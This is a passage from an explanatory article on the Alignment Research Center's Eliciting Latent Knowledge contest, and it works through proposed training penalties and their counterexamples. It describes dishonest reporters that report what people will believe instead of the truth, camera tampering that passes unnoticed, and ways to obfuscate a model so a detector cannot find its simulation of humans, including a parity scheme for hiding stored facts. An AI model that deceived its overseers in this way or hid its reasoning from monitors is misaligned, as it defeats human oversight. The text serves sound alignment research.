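A reporter penalised for every step will read the prediction from the beginning and stop once reading further would improve its answer by less than the added penalty is worth. It therefore benefits from any argument that the answer is already determined. For instance, it might run a faster, cruder simulation and answer when the result is certain enough.

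An honest reporter gives the answer "the diamond is safe" only when it has found an argument that the diamond will be in the room. The counterexample is a reporter that gives this answer when it can show either that the diamond will be in the room or that people will believe it is. This second reporter never has to read further into the prediction than the honest one, and it sometimes stops earlier. Whether it gives a wrong answer depends on which of the two claims it can establish first.

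In the story of the ripping screen, the predictor works out the theft long before it works out what people will believe. A more careful robber reverses the order:

1. The robber first tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond in place whatever happens, and leaves no clue that a person could find.
2. The robber will go on to steal the diamond only if the theft can go undetected. The predictor has not yet worked out whether it will happen.
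3. The shortcut reporter can already show that people will believe the diamond is safe, so it answers that the diamond is safe and stops reading.
4. The robber takes the diamond. The predictor represents the theft in its later variables, but the reporter never looks at them.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the reporter could stop even sooner, answering that the diamond is safe once it can show that people are very unlikely to be very confident that the diamond is gone. People label only the questions they think they can answer unambiguously, so a scene that would leave them unsure is unlikely to count against the reporter.

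An example with made-up numbers shows why training would favour the shortcut. Suppose the video takes 100 steps to predict and the reporters' own work is negligible. In nine out of ten training scenes, the prediction settles the truth at step 40 and people's belief only at step 100. In the tenth, it settles belief at step 10 and the truth at step 40, and the diamond is safe, perhaps because the robber gave up after tampering with the camera.

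| Reporter | Steps in nine scenes out of ten | Steps in the tenth | Average steps | Wrong answers in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 40 | 40 | 40 | None |
| Human simulator that waits for the video | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Shortcut reporter | 40 | 10 | 37 | None |

The penalty rules out the plain human simulator, but the shortcut reporter has a lower loss than the direct translator, whatever the value of λ. It saves 30 steps in a tenth of the scenes, or three steps on average, and loses no accuracy because people's beliefs are true in every training scene.

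Suppose that, after training, a robber tampers with the camera in the same way and does steal the diamond. The direct translator reads to step 40 and answers that the diamond is gone, but the shortcut reporter stops at step 10 and answers that it is safe. People watching the video see a diamond on its pedestal, so they have no reason to doubt the shortcut reporter's answer.

Christiano and colleagues note that the vault's own AI could tamper in this way, so it would not help much if such robbers were rare. The AI searches for plans that look good. If the reporter catches every other kind of tampering, disabling the camera first may be the only kind that still gets a reassuring answer, so the search would tend to find it.

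### Could training remove the shortcut?

Looking for early arguments takes computation, and in a small predictor the search might cost more than it saves. In the illustration, the shortcut pays off when

30 × q × c > s

where q is the fraction of training scenes in which belief is settled first, c is the cost of one predictor step, and s is the extra cost of searching, averaged over all questions. If one step takes a billion operations and q is one in ten, the reporter can spend up to three billion operations on the search and still come out ahead. If q is only one in 10,000, it can spend three million. The cost of working out what people will believe depends mainly on the human's Bayes net, which need not grow with the predictor. For any q above zero, then, a large enough predictor makes the shortcut worthwhile.

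If q were exactly zero, the shortcut would save nothing. Developers could try to leave out every scene in which belief is settled first, for instance by removing any in which something happens to the camera early on. But to be sure of finding them all, they would need to know when the predictor has worked out the truth, which is much the same problem as translating its state.

Adding scenes in which the robber succeeds does not help either, because people would label those scenes "safe", and the direct translator would lose accuracy on them while the shortcut reporter would not. Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about this situation: if an evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every agent that always earns the best possible evaluations is a simulator of the evaluator.

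Their impossibility theorem does not cover the penalty on late variables, because it applies only to training methods that do not favour one equally capable agent over another. The counterexample shows that a penalty can steer training away from the human simulator and still fail to select the honest reporter.

This counterexample is the fifth of nine featured in the contest. The Alignment Research Center also applied it to a proposal to reward a reporter when its answers help a person predict the rest of the video. The human simulator does well at this because it has already used the whole predicted video to choose its answers. Penalising that extra computation fails again in cases where the predictor can compute that tampering will succeed before it computes what actually happens.

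### What the penalty still achieves

In nine training scenes out of ten, the shortcut reporter stops at step 40, which it can do only by detecting from the predictor's state whether the diamond is there. So although the reporter is dishonest, it must contain something like the direct translator.

In the same illustration, a reporter without the dishonest rule about what people will believe needs 40 steps on average instead of 37. A reporter that can't translate has to wait for people's belief to be settled in every scene, which takes 100 steps in nine scenes and 10 in the tenth, or 91 on average. Translation therefore saves 54 steps and the dishonest rule saves 3, so under these numbers training gives the reporter a much stronger incentive to learn translation. The incentive would be weaker if translation took a lot of computation or if the truth were usually settled late.

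As with the time penalty, developers would still have to extract the honest part from the tricks around it. Christiano and colleagues are most hopeful about combining the penalties on computation time and late variables with checks that a reporter's answers are consistent across inputs. They think it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that improved versions would make a typical bad reporter rely on knowledge of direct translation.

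Christiano and colleagues are less hopeful about predictors that do some learning of their own. To predict what happens in the vault, a predictor might train a small model of how certain objects interact, and this inner model could contain knowledge that appears nowhere else. The reporter would then have to train an inner reporter to read it, and that inner reporter might also simulate a human. A penalty on late variables could in principle carry over and push the inner reporter towards the early parts of the inner model. They doubt that it would, because finding the inner reporter takes far more computation than using it to answer a question. The time saved would therefore depend mostly on how quickly the reporter could find an inner reporter, and very little on how far into the inner model that inner reporter had to read.

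They still recommend that a developer who had to act with little preparation try the version that supplies only noise. The developer would use it as one of many regularisers, in different combinations, to train a varied group of reporters, and would treat an action as problematic if any reporter reported tampering. One reader objected that penalties on complexity, computation time and late variables would probably make matters worse in practice. Paul Christiano found this plausible for complexity and somewhat less so for computation time, but not very plausible for a well-designed penalty on late variables.

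## Limiting or compressing what the reporter can read

The penalty on late variables depends on when the predictor computes the values a reporter reads. Bryan Chen, Jacob Hilton, Holden Karnofsky, Thane Ruthenis, Maria Shakhova and Kevin Wang entered proposals that restrict what a reporter can read in other ways. The human simulator needs the predicted video and the direct translator does not, so the right restriction might leave a reporter with enough information to translate but too little to simulate.

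The Alignment Research Center describes four such restrictions, without saying who proposed which. Many entries combined several of them.

- The loss rises with the number of variables the reporter reads.
- An extra model, the reconstructor, sees the same activations as the reporter and tries to predict parts of the video from them. The loss rises if it succeeds.
- The reporter's architecture forces it to do much of its computation after seeing only a small part of the predictor's state.
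- Each of many reporters sees a different random subset of the activations, in the hope that some of these reporters will be honest.

The counterexample depends on how the activations are chosen. The reporter may choose them separately for each scene, the designer may fix them in advance for each question, or the choice may be random.

### Letting the reporter choose

In the simplest version, a reporter may read whatever it likes, and

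loss = answer loss + λ × number of activations read

Limiting what the reporter can read looks promising in the Game of Life example. A glider fits into a patch of three by three cells, so the translator can look for one by checking nine cells in each grid history. The simulator needs the counts of live cells from which people infer where the objects are, which is 5,000 numbers for 100 blocks over 50 time steps.

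The comparison reverses if the predictor is large enough. In the earlier example with 10 trillion variables, translation uses a thousandth of them, or 10 billion. A minute of video at 30 frames a second and a million pixels per frame contains only 1.8 billion numbers, so a penalty on the number of values read would favour the simulator. The loss also has to penalise the reporter's own computation, as with the penalty on late variables, or a reporter could recompute what it does not read.

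A reconstructor measures how much the chosen activations reveal about the video, instead of counting them. Training improves the reconstructor's predictions while pushing the reporter towards activations from which the reconstructor can predict little.

A made-up example shows why this might favour honesty. Suppose a developer runs the predictor on 1,000 scenes. In 500 of them the diamond is in place and the video shows it. In 400 it is gone and the video shows an empty pedestal. In the other 100 it is gone, but a fake picture shows it in place. Before seeing any activations, the reconstructor has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether the video shows a diamond, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. An activation that records what the video shows removes all of this uncertainty, while one that records whether the diamond is really there removes only 0.61 bits, because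 the video can show either picture when the diamond is gone. The second activation, which an honest reporter would use, therefore has the lower penalty.

The whole advantage comes from the 100 fakes, because in the other 900 scenes the two activations always agree and the reconstructor learns the same amount from either. People cannot label the fakes correctly, so a clean training set leaves them out. But the reconstructor needs only the predicted video, not human labels, so a developer can apply the penalty to scenes that nobody could label.

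According to the Alignment Research Center, both penalties fail for almost the same reason as the penalty on late variables. It may take fewer activations to determine what people will believe than what is true. If the reporter can choose which activations to read for each scene, training can favour one that reads the smaller set in scenes where that is enough and answers dishonestly there. The penalty that uses a reconstructor has the equivalent problem when some set of activations determines what people will believe but reveals less about the video than any set that determines the truth.

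A reporter that gives the answer people would believe can reveal less about the video than a translator does. People form their belief by watching the video, but their belief about the diamond is only one small fact about it. Suppose the predictor has no single activation for the diamond, only activations for the particles on and around the pedestal. A translator that reads these also reveals how the diamond glints and where the shadows fall, which is worth 20 bits about the picture. In a tenth of the training scenes, a thief reprograms the camera to edit out all signs of a theft and then gives up. A reporter that reads the one activation recording the reprogramming can answer that the diamond is safe without reading anything else, which reveals about one bit.

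Averaged over the training scenes, this reporter reveals 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 = 18.1 bits, plus at most half a bit for checking the extra activation every time, while the translator reveals 20 bits. Both answer every training question correctly, so training favours the reporter that stops early. If a thief later reprograms the camera and takes the diamond, that reporter still answers that the diamond is safe.

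### Fixing the set in advance

A reporter cannot take such shortcuts if it has to read the same activations in every scene. The shortcut reporter described earlier gained by stopping early in one scene out of ten. The shared set of activations has to include what the reporter needs in the other nine, so it gains nothing by stopping early and there is no longer a reason for training to favour the shortcut.

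The Alignment Research Center considers letting the reporter read a different small part of the predictor's state for each question. If the predictor simulates the world cell by cell, the part for a question about the diamond at noon might be the cells around the pedestal at noon. Training could search for the right part, so the designer would need to know only that some small part is enough to answer the question, not how the predictor represents a diamond.

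However, a predictor need not store facts in predictable places. In the counterexample, the predictor keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. The location of the claim about the diamond may depend on what else the predictor has detected and in what order, or on details of its workings unrelated to the diamond. A reporter that can read only a few fixed places might be unable to answer most questions.

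Suppose the list has 1,000 places and the claim about the diamond is equally likely to be in any of them. A fixed set of 50 places contains the claim in 5% of scenes. A set that contains it in 95% of scenes needs 950 places, which would also hold most of the claims about what the camera shows. A reporter could instead search the list until it found the right claim, but the places it read would then vary from scene to scene, so the counterexample to adaptive choice would apply again.

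Another proposal makes the reporter do most of its computation before it has seen much of the state. A translator may be able to search the state one region at a time, keeping only its findings, but a simulator may need the whole video before it can work out what people will conclude. The simulator might then not have enough time left to finish.

The faster simulation is, the more finely the designer has to divide the state. In the illustration with 10 trillion variables, translation takes 10 billion steps and simulation takes a million. If the reporter sees the state in 1,000 equal parts, with 10 million steps for each, the translator has exactly enough time. But the simulator can store the video, wait for the last part, and finish with nine million steps to spare. The allowance for each part falls below the million steps that simulation needs only if there are more than 10,000 parts. Even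 then, the simulator might keep up by updating its conclusions as the video arrives, as people do while they watch.

The Alignment Research Center gives no separate counterexample for this architecture. The designer still has to decide which part of the state comes first. If the reporter chooses the order, it can look for early signs of what people will believe. If the designer fixes the order, related facts may arrive far apart, and the translator may discard a fact before reaching the others that show it is relevant.

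### Showing each reporter a random subset

A developer can train many reporters, each on a random set of the predictor's activations, without knowing where the predictor stores particular information. Some sets may contain everything needed for translation but lack something needed for simulation. Simulation would not give accurate answers on such a set, so training might produce a translator.

The objection is that simulation may depend on far fewer activations than translation. The Alignment Research Center notes that every set of activations that permits translation might then, with high probability, also permit simulation. Whether this happens depends on how large the difference is and how many different groups of activations would be enough for simulation.

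Suppose a random set keeps each activation with probability p. Translation needs T particular activations, and simulation needs all the members of any one of g separate groups, each with s activations. If none of these overlap, then

share of useful sets = p^T × (1 − p^s)^g

The first factor is the chance that a set contains everything needed for translation. The second is the chance that the set lacks at least one activation from each group that would permit simulation.

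With p = 0.995, T = 500 and s = 5, about 8% of random sets permit translation. The table shows how many of these also block simulation.

| Groups that would each permit simulation | Share of translation-permitting sets that block simulation | Random sets needed, on average, to get one that permits only translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 40 | 500 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,600 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 66,000 | 810,000 |
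| 20 | 1 in 10^32 | 1.6 × 10^33 |

With a single group, the counterexample fails, even though translation needs a hundred times as many activations as simulation. In an ensemble of 10,000 reporters, about 816 would have sets that permit translation, and about 20 of those sets would also block simulation. With 20 groups, no ensemble that anyone could train would be likely to include even one set that does both. Changing p wouldn't fix this, because even the best value for 20 groups, about 0.964, yields only one such set in about 3 × 10^23.

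With these numbers, the counterexample works only if the information that simulation uses is redundant. It is easy to imagine such redundancy in a video, where a diamond that nobody touches appears in every frame and any of many short stretches might show a person all they need to know. But if the only sign of a theft is a screen that rips near the end, a random set is more likely to omit it.

A much larger difference between the numbers of activations that translation and simulation need could replace the redundancy. With one group, even the best value of p makes only about one set in 2.7 × T/s useful. For T = 500 and s = 5, that is one in about 270. If translation needs 10 billion activations and simulation needs a thousand, it is about one in 27 million. Each reporter trained on such a set would need 10 billion steps to translate an answer, so 27 million reporters would need about 27,000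 times as much computation as a predictor that takes 10 trillion steps. ARC allows far less extra computation than that, so this difference alone would defeat the random-subset proposal.

The calculation assumes that the translator fails if even one activation is missing, which may be too strict. If it could lose any 10% of its 500 activations and still answer correctly, a developer could keep each activation with probability 0.92. The translator would then work with about 96% of the possible sets, and a third of those sets would block a simulator that needs one particular group of five activations. But if any of 20 groups were enough for simulation, fewer than one set in a billion would block it. The developer is therefore better off when information about the diamond is spread widely through the state and information about the video is not.

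Dropping activations in correlated patterns might overcome some of this redundancy. If all 20 groups lost a member in the same 2.5% of sets, the odds would return to those for a single group. But arranging this would require some idea of which activations carry the same information about the video. The Alignment Research Center thinks such patterns may be stronger than other ways of making a reporter depend on fewer or different activations, but similar in kind, and expects the same counterexamples to apply.

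### Finding the honest reporter in an ensemble

Suppose there is no such redundancy, and 20 of the 10,000 reporters in the ensemble have sets that permit translation but not simulation. About 9,750 of the sets permit simulation. If all the reporters trained on those sets simulate, a majority vote will always give their answer.

Some entries trained several reporters on different data or from different random starting points. The Alignment Research Center discusses selecting reporters that agree with one another in such an ensemble. This can help only if the ensemble already contains direct translators, and if training favours particular human simulators, those simulators will tend to benefit more from it. The Center also holds that getting even one direct translator into an ensemble would provide most of the benefit, if the rule is to distrust a plan whenever any reporter reports tampering.

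That rule can use a lone translator, but disagreement among reporters does not show which one is the translator. An entrant who had submitted a related idea assumed that translators would be rarer than simulators, and suggested giving many reporters unfamiliar inputs and looking for the minority that behaved differently. Another participant answered that there are exponentially many ways to modify a human simulator so that it behaves differently outside the training data. Each modified simulator might be more likely to result from training than the translator, and each could form its own cluster of similar reporters. An unusual answer might therefore come from a modified simulator. In a large ensemble, a rule that reacts to every unusual answer could reject most harmless plans.

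### Hiding part of the video

Some entries randomly removed parts of the input or other data instead of activations. For example, if training hides the rip in the ripping-screen story from the models, the human simulator has to work out whether there was a clue before it can predict the label. Entrants hoped this would be particularly difficult for a simulator.

The Alignment Research Center responds with a modified simulator that gives the best answers it can when uncertain about what people saw. It also uses the fact that people label a scene only if they are confident. This rules out many possible versions of the missing part of the video, because people would not have labelled a video that left them unsure. The simulator might, for example, use the predictor's forecast of the missing frames and answer as a person would after seeing the most likely ones.

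Inference can be harder from an incomplete video than from a complete one, but this is true of any predictor that works from incomplete observations, so it does not count specifically against simulation. If simulating a person was originally much simpler and faster than translating, the modified simulation can be as well.

One reader of the contest rules suggested withholding information more systematically. A weak predictor would get a blurred or partial view of the room, and a strong predictor would get a sharp, complete one. People would label scenes with the strong predictor's help, while the reporter learned to report the weak predictor's beliefs. A reporter that only imitated a person watching the blurred view would make mistakes in training. However, a reporter could estimate what the labellers had seen and reproduce their conclusions, which is the modified simulator again. The labels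 also wouldn't help with tampering that fools even people who have the sharp view.

### Compressing the state into a summary

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize for a proposal that compresses the predictor's state before the reporter reads it, as did the anonymous entrant P. The Alignment Research Center describes a version in which another model, the compressor, turns the state into a summary called Z. The reporter sees only Z and has to answer a large set of questions, S. Training can limit what Z contains in either of two ways:

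- The loss rises with the length of Z, so that training discards whatever the answers do not require.
- The loss rises if a reconstructor can predict the video from Z.

The hope is that Z will hold enough information for the reporter to answer honestly but too little for it to guess in detail what people will believe. Answering dishonestly would then be riskier, because the reporter could not tell when people would accept a false answer.

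Compression has an advantage over restricting the reporter to a fixed set of activations. If the predictor stores its claims in an unordered list, the compressor can search the whole list for the claim about the diamond and always write it in the same place in Z, where the reporter can find it. Because a single summary has to serve every question in S, the compressor also cannot stop once it has found enough to answer one of them.

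But the compressor still has access to the entire state, including the predicted video, so it can simulate the human itself. In the counterexample, the compressor computes how probable the human would consider different worlds, merges all worlds with the same answers to S, and encodes the result as briefly as possible, so that the reporter only has to decode it.

Such a summary would be short because, in information theory, the code with the shortest average length uses about −log₂ q bits for an outcome of probability q, so likely outcomes get short codes and unlikely ones long codes. Suppose S contains only two questions, and the human regards the four possible pairs of answers as follows.

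| Is the diamond on the pedestal? | Has anyone entered? | Probability in the human's view | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1/2 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | 10 |
| No | Yes | 1/8 | 110 |
| No | No | 1/8 | 111 |

If scenes occur as often as the human expects, the average code has 1.75 digits, compared with the two always needed to write a separate digit for each answer. The saving can be much larger with many related questions, because most combinations of answers make no sense to a person and almost never occur.

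This summary also satisfies the reconstructor penalty as far as the task allows. It contains only what follows from the answers to S, so the reconstructor can predict only what those answers imply. The summary is also much shorter than one that keeps parts of the predictor's state for the reporter to translate. Such a summary might need the positions of hundreds of particles to describe the diamond, and most of those positions would mean nothing to the people asking.

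An honest compressor could use the same code to write down the *true* answers. When people label a scene correctly, the true answers are the same as the believed answers, so the honest and dishonest summaries are identical and neither penalty separates them. The problem of getting a direct translator instead of a human simulator has moved from the reporter to the compressor.

If the penalty is on length, adding scenes without labels could make the problem worse. Suppose a thief enters, takes the diamond and leaves a perfect fake picture. The true answers have the code 110, but a person who trusts the video believes the answers with the code 0, so the dishonest summary is two digits shorter. This happens because a successful deception makes the scene look ordinary to a person, and the code gives ordinary scenes the shortest descriptions.

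A reconstructor penalty would have the opposite effect in that scene because, as in the example with 1,000 scenes, the truth reveals less about the video than the appearance does. But the penalty favours summaries that reveal little about the video, whether or not they are true. A compressor that could recognise scenes without labels might lower its penalty further by writing arbitrary answers for them.

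### Whether a compressor could find the shortest summary

The Alignment Research Center is less sure of this counterexample than of those against choosing activations. It acknowledges that compression does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder, and that the optimal code might take too much computation to find.

The most direct method calculates the distribution of human answers by listing every possible world. Two yes-or-no questions have only four combinations of answers, but 300 have about 2 × 10^90. No compressor could go through them all, so it would need an approximation, and the best practical one might be direct translation.

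In some settings, there are approximations to the optimal code that take little computation. One standard technique, arithmetic coding, encodes the answers one at a time. It needs only the probability of each answer given those already encoded, so it never lists whole combinations of answers. With 300 questions, it would need 300 such probabilities for each scene.

Those probabilities may be hard to calculate. The contest's assumption that human inference is easy covers only the inference a simulator needs to answer each training question correctly. Inference could be that easy and still be too hard for near-optimal compression, which also requires good estimates of how likely each answer is given the others, including answers to questions people are unsure about.

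The Alignment Research Center therefore makes the further pessimistic assumption that an approximation using few resources exists. In practice, it expects the best compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and something more like imitation of people in others. Answers based on such a summary would be honest for some questions and merely believable for others, and people could not tell which were which from the labelled scenes.

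## Penalising reporters that work with many predictors or contain a model of the human

A dishonest compressor needs only the video from the predictor, because the answers people would give depend only on what they see. It would therefore work equally well with any other predictor that forecast the same video. Christiano and colleagues suggest treating this as evidence of dishonesty and penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. Some contest entrants extended this penalty, while others tried to detect the model of human reasoning that a human simulator has to contain.

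### A dictionary for one predictor

A direct translator works like a dictionary for a particular predictor's variables. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, it might decide whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether variables 38 and 187 of the predictor are equal. The test makes sense only if those variables have the meanings it relies on. If the predictor is organised differently, the translator's answers are gibberish. The human simulator reads only the variables for the two parts of the video, so its answers stay plausible with every predictor that represents video in the same way.

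Suppose a predictor has 1,000 variables besides the video, and a developer renumbers them at random. The human simulator's answers don't change. The translator's test for a diamond still works only if the two variables it compares end up in places 38 and 187, in either order, which happens in about one renumbering in 500,000. If the translator relies on ten such tests, each with its own pair of variables, all ten still work in about one renumbering in 10^57.

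Christiano and colleagues propose to add the following term to the loss, alongside a penalty on complexity or computation time:

penalty = log(number of predictors the reporter works with)

Working with many predictors therefore *raises* the loss, since it suggests that the reporter ignores everything in the predictor except the video. The sign is easy to get wrong because engineers usually value components that work in many systems. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so each concept in the translator's dictionary lowers the penalty by a roughly fixed amount. In base 2, each of the ten tests above lowers it by about 19.

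Roughly, a reporter "works with" a predictor if the reporter's answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted video. The answers need not be true, so a developer can apply this test to any predictor, even one that nobody understands.

### Searching for a simpler predictor

Nobody can count all the predictors that a reporter works with, so the pseudocode in the ARC report makes a rough estimate of how common they are from the length of the simplest one. If one program in 1,000 works with the reporter, it takes about 10 bits to single out a program that does; if only one in a million works, it takes about 20.

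In simplified form, the procedure is:

```
mismatch(predictor):
    state = predictor's state for a sampled scene and action
    video = second part of the video, generated from that state
    question = one that a person thinks is unambiguous
    answer = reporter(question, state)
    return how implausible a person finds the answer, given the video

L(predictor) = mismatch(predictor) + size of predictor

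alternative = predictor found by lowering L, starting from the real one

penalty = L(real predictor) − L(alternative) + size of reporter
```

A model's size is the sum of its squared parameters, as in the complexity penalty. The search starts from the real predictor and uses gradient descent to remove whatever the reporter does not need. If the reporter needs only a video, the search can remove almost everything else, so L(alternative) is small and the penalty is large. If the reporter depends on the predictor's inner workings, removing them ruins its answers, so the search ends close to the real predictor and the first two terms of the penalty nearly cancel.

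Christiano and colleagues describe this as penalising the predictor for any complexity beyond what it needs to be consistent with the reporter. The reporter's own complexity is penalised too, but a reporter that works with few predictors reduces the penalty on the predictor's complexity.

This simple form of the procedure has a flaw, because the simplest predictor consistent with a reporter is usually certain that nothing interesting will happen. It generates an endless video of an untouched room, the reporter answers that the diamond is safe, and anyone watching agrees. Even a direct translator might pass this test with a trivial predictor and lose its discount. Christiano and colleagues suggest checking conditional probabilities as well as single answers. A person knows, for example, that a block usually stays where it is but sometimes moves, so a predictor that gives nearly every event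 too low a probability would fail. They have no general way to build such checks, which would have to tolerate human errors without becoming trivial, but they don't regard this as the main obstacle.

Searching for a new alternative predictor at every training step would be very slow, so a developer would train one alongside the real predictor and reuse it. A worse problem with a separate search is that the reporter can lower its penalty by making the search difficult. If gradient descent cannot find a simpler predictor that works, L(alternative) stays high even if one exists. Christiano and colleagues think a real version would need to examine training in detail and measure how much the reporter helps to compress each step of gradient descent.

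### Parameters that do double duty

The penalty can be justified in terms of description length. The justification relies on the same idea as Hubinger and Woolverton's circuit distillation prior, that a translator reveals a lot about the predictor it fits, while a simulator reveals little. The translator's parameters might therefore both define the reporter and describe part of the predictor.

Let P, D and H be the lengths of the predictor, the direct translator and the human simulator, and let s be the amount of the translator's description that also describes the predictor. The total lengths are then

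predictor and translator = P + D − s

predictor and simulator = P + H

The honest pair is shorter when s > D − H. The overlap s cannot exceed the length of either the predictor or the translator, so the shortest possible total length for the honest pair is max(P, D).

Suppose, for illustration, that the translator has length 100 and the simulator has length 20. A plain complexity penalty then favours the simulator by 80.

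| Length of predictor | Best total with the translator | Total with the simulator | Shorter pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 110 | Honest |
| 80 | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 30 | 100 | 50 | Dishonest |

The pseudocode gives the same totals if the search works perfectly. With a predictor of length 90, the alternative for the translator is as long as the real predictor, so the penalty is 90 − 90 + 100 = 100. For the simulator, the search can remove nearly all of the predictor, so the penalty is 90 − 0 + 20 = 110.

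These totals are the best case for the translator. In this illustration, the honest pair wins only if at least 80 of the translator's 100 units also describe the predictor, however long the predictor is. The argument doesn't guarantee such a large overlap. Most of a dictionary entry for "diamond" might explain a human idea that plays no part in the predictor's calculations.

### The reporter that memorises its predictor

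The breaker's counterexample is a human simulator that also contains a description of the predictor it expects. Before answering a question, it checks whether the actual predictor matches that description. It answers as a person would if the predictor matches, and outputs nonsense otherwise. This reporter is as dishonest as the original human simulator, but it gets the lowest possible specificity penalty because it works with exactly one predictor.

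The checking takes very little computation. One random spot check before each question is enough to spoil some of the reporter's answers whenever the predictor differs from its description, so the reporter need not compare the two in full. If another predictor differs from the expected one in 1% of the places that the reporter might check, a single check turns about 1% of the answers into nonsense. Ten checks per question spoil about 10%, and a hundred spoil about 63%. Christiano and colleagues note that a few checks can easily make this reporter *more* sensitive to the predictor's details than the direct translator.

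The only substantial addition to its length is the description of the predictor, which brings the total to H + P. Whether a developer can defeat it by giving specificity more weight therefore depends on the lengths involved. Suppose the predictor has length 30 and each reporter's score is its own length minus w times the length of the shortest predictor it works with. The reporter with the lowest score wins.

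| Reporter | Its length | Shortest predictor it works with | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 2 | Score, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Plain human simulator | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Memorising simulator | 50 | 30 | 20 | −10 | −40 |

Raising w to 3 lets the translator beat the plain simulator, but the memorising simulator receives the same discount, so it stays 50 units ahead of the translator at every weight. If the predictor had length 90, the memorising simulator would be 110 units long and the translator would stay 10 units ahead at every weight. As in the previous calculation, the outcome depends on whether D is smaller than P + H.

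### Huge predictors with short descriptions

The counterexample therefore needs a predictor with a short description. The objections to penalising complexity and computation time needed a very large predictor, because only then is translation long and slow. A predictor can be very large and still have a short description if it reuses the same parameters in many places, which is called weight sharing.

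The clearest case is the Game of Life, whose whole rule fits in a table of 18 entries, one for each combination of a cell's present state and its number of live neighbours. A predictor that tracks 100 blocks of a million cells for 50 steps applies this table to five billion variables. The memorising reporter needs to store only the table. For a spot check, it picks a cell and a time, reads ten of the five billion values (the cell, its eight neighbours and the cell's next state), and tests whether they follow the rule. The translator still needs its long table of cell patterns.

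A predictor based on the laws of physics would be similar. Christiano and colleagues observe that the penalty and its justification fail here for the same reason: a predictor that already has a short description leaves little for the translator's parameters to compress.

Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that physical laws alone do not predict what will happen in a room. The predictor also needs information about which arrangements of atoms are likely at the start, and must give a high probability to those that make up people. This information includes everything the predictor has learned about human psychology, so it cannot be short. In the illustration, it would lengthen P and help the translator, provided that the translator's dictionary described some of it. Christiano and colleagues reply that a predictor might not store this information at all. It could start from simpler conditions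 out of which people evolve, or run some other learning process that produces them. They do not think the penalty can solve the problem, but don't consider the question completely settled.

The result also depends on what the penalty counts. The circuit distillation prior measures size in logic gates, so a circuit that applies the same rule in five billion places needs gates for each place, even if the rule has a short description. Spot checks also require many gates, because a circuit of two-input gates needs at least about as many gates as there are places it might check. This is consistent with Hubinger and Woolverton's argument against such tests.

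### Reporters that are one edit away from working widely

The memorising reporter is specific to one predictor only because of its check. Without the check, it is an ordinary human simulator that works with every predictor of the same video. Two contest entries, which the Alignment Research Center describes without naming the entrants, tried to exploit this by penalising any reporter that already works with many predictors or could easily be modified to do so.

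Suppose deleting the check is an edit of 2 units. The direct translator contains no human simulator, so the shortest edit that makes it work with many predictors is to replace it with a simulator written from scratch, which takes 20 units in the earlier illustration. A penalty on reporters with short edits would then favour the translator.

Any reporter is also at most those 20 units away from one that works with many predictors, because anybody can replace it with a newly written human simulator. The translator's advantage under this penalty therefore can't exceed the length of a human simulator, and it disappears if a dishonest reporter is equally hard to modify.

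### Looking for the human inside the reporter

A more direct approach is to look inside the reporter for the human's Bayes net, or for calculations similar to a person's. The Alignment Research Center lists three ways in which entrants proposed to detect this:

- An additional model reads the reporter's activations and tries to predict human behaviour from them.
- The developer measures how much the reporter must change before it becomes a good predictor of human behaviour.
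- The developer looks for similarities in structure between the reporter and a model that is known to predict human behaviour accurately.

All three proposals need to measure how well a reporter predicts human behaviour separately from how well it answers questions. The training questions cannot provide such a measure, since people's beliefs about them are true. Entrants could instead use questions that leave people unsure, which the training data excludes, or ask how confident people would be. Unlike a translator, a simulator must represent a person's doubts to predict which answer the person would favour.

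Scenes with successful deceptions would also work. In the earlier example with 1,000 scenes, 100 of which show a convincing fake, somebody who knows only whether the diamond is really there can predict what viewers believe in 900 scenes, while somebody who can read the simulator's conclusions can predict it in all 1,000. The developer only needs to record what viewers believe about the scenes, including the fakes, and doesn't need to know which scenes are fake.

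Calvin McCarter's proposal, which received an honorable mention, aims to make the reporter "mind-blind", meaning that its internal state should contain nothing useful for working out what people think. It uses three models:

1. A deliberate human simulator reads the predictor's state and a question about what a person believes, and learns to predict how the person would answer and explain the answer.
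2. A detector reads the reporter's activations and learns to predict the activations of the deliberate simulator.
3. The reporter learns to answer questions about the world correctly while making the detector as inaccurate as possible.

The reporter and the detector train against each other, so the reporter's loss is

loss = answer loss + λ × accuracy of the detector

McCarter bases the penalty on the reporter's activations because a penalty on its outputs would be easy to evade. A dishonest reporter could contain an excellent model of people but give bad predictions about them when asked. It might even arrange its parameters to hide the model. McCarter argues that the model is harder to hide while it is running, since the reporter has to simulate a person on real data without its activations resembling such a simulation. McCarter had not fully worked out whether the proposal survived the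 known counterexamples.

Another entrant, who did not win a prize, also wanted to train a human simulator on purpose, by penalising it for reporting that the diamond was gone when people would have believed a false answer. Training would then penalise the real reporter for using a similar amount of computation. This version is easier to evade than McCarter's. In ARC's test case, simulating the human takes far less computation than translating, so a reporter that simulates the human could add useless steps until the amounts no longer matched.

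### The obfuscated simulator

The Alignment Research Center gives one counterexample to all these entries, including the two that penalise reporters with short edits. Any reporter can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten as a more complicated program that gives the same answers but that nobody can easily adapt to another task. An obfuscated human simulator would perform badly on whatever extra test of human prediction the designer had chosen, and it would not make it any easier to build a good predictor of human behaviour. If human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, the obfuscated simulator can still be simpler and faster than translation.

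A simple scheme shows how this might defeat a detector like McCarter's. Suppose a reporter has 1,000 activations that are each 0 or 1, and has to store one fact, such as whether a viewer would be suspicious. It sets nine of them at random, then sets a tenth so that the ten add up to an odd number if the viewer would be suspicious and an even number if not. The reporter can read the fact back by adding the same ten. A detector would have to find them among about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten. Any nine of the right ones look random, so a nearly correct guess does no better than chance and gives gradient descent nothing to improve on. McCarter's training method would itself encourage such a scheme, because it lowers the reporter's loss whenever scrambling makes the detector less accurate.

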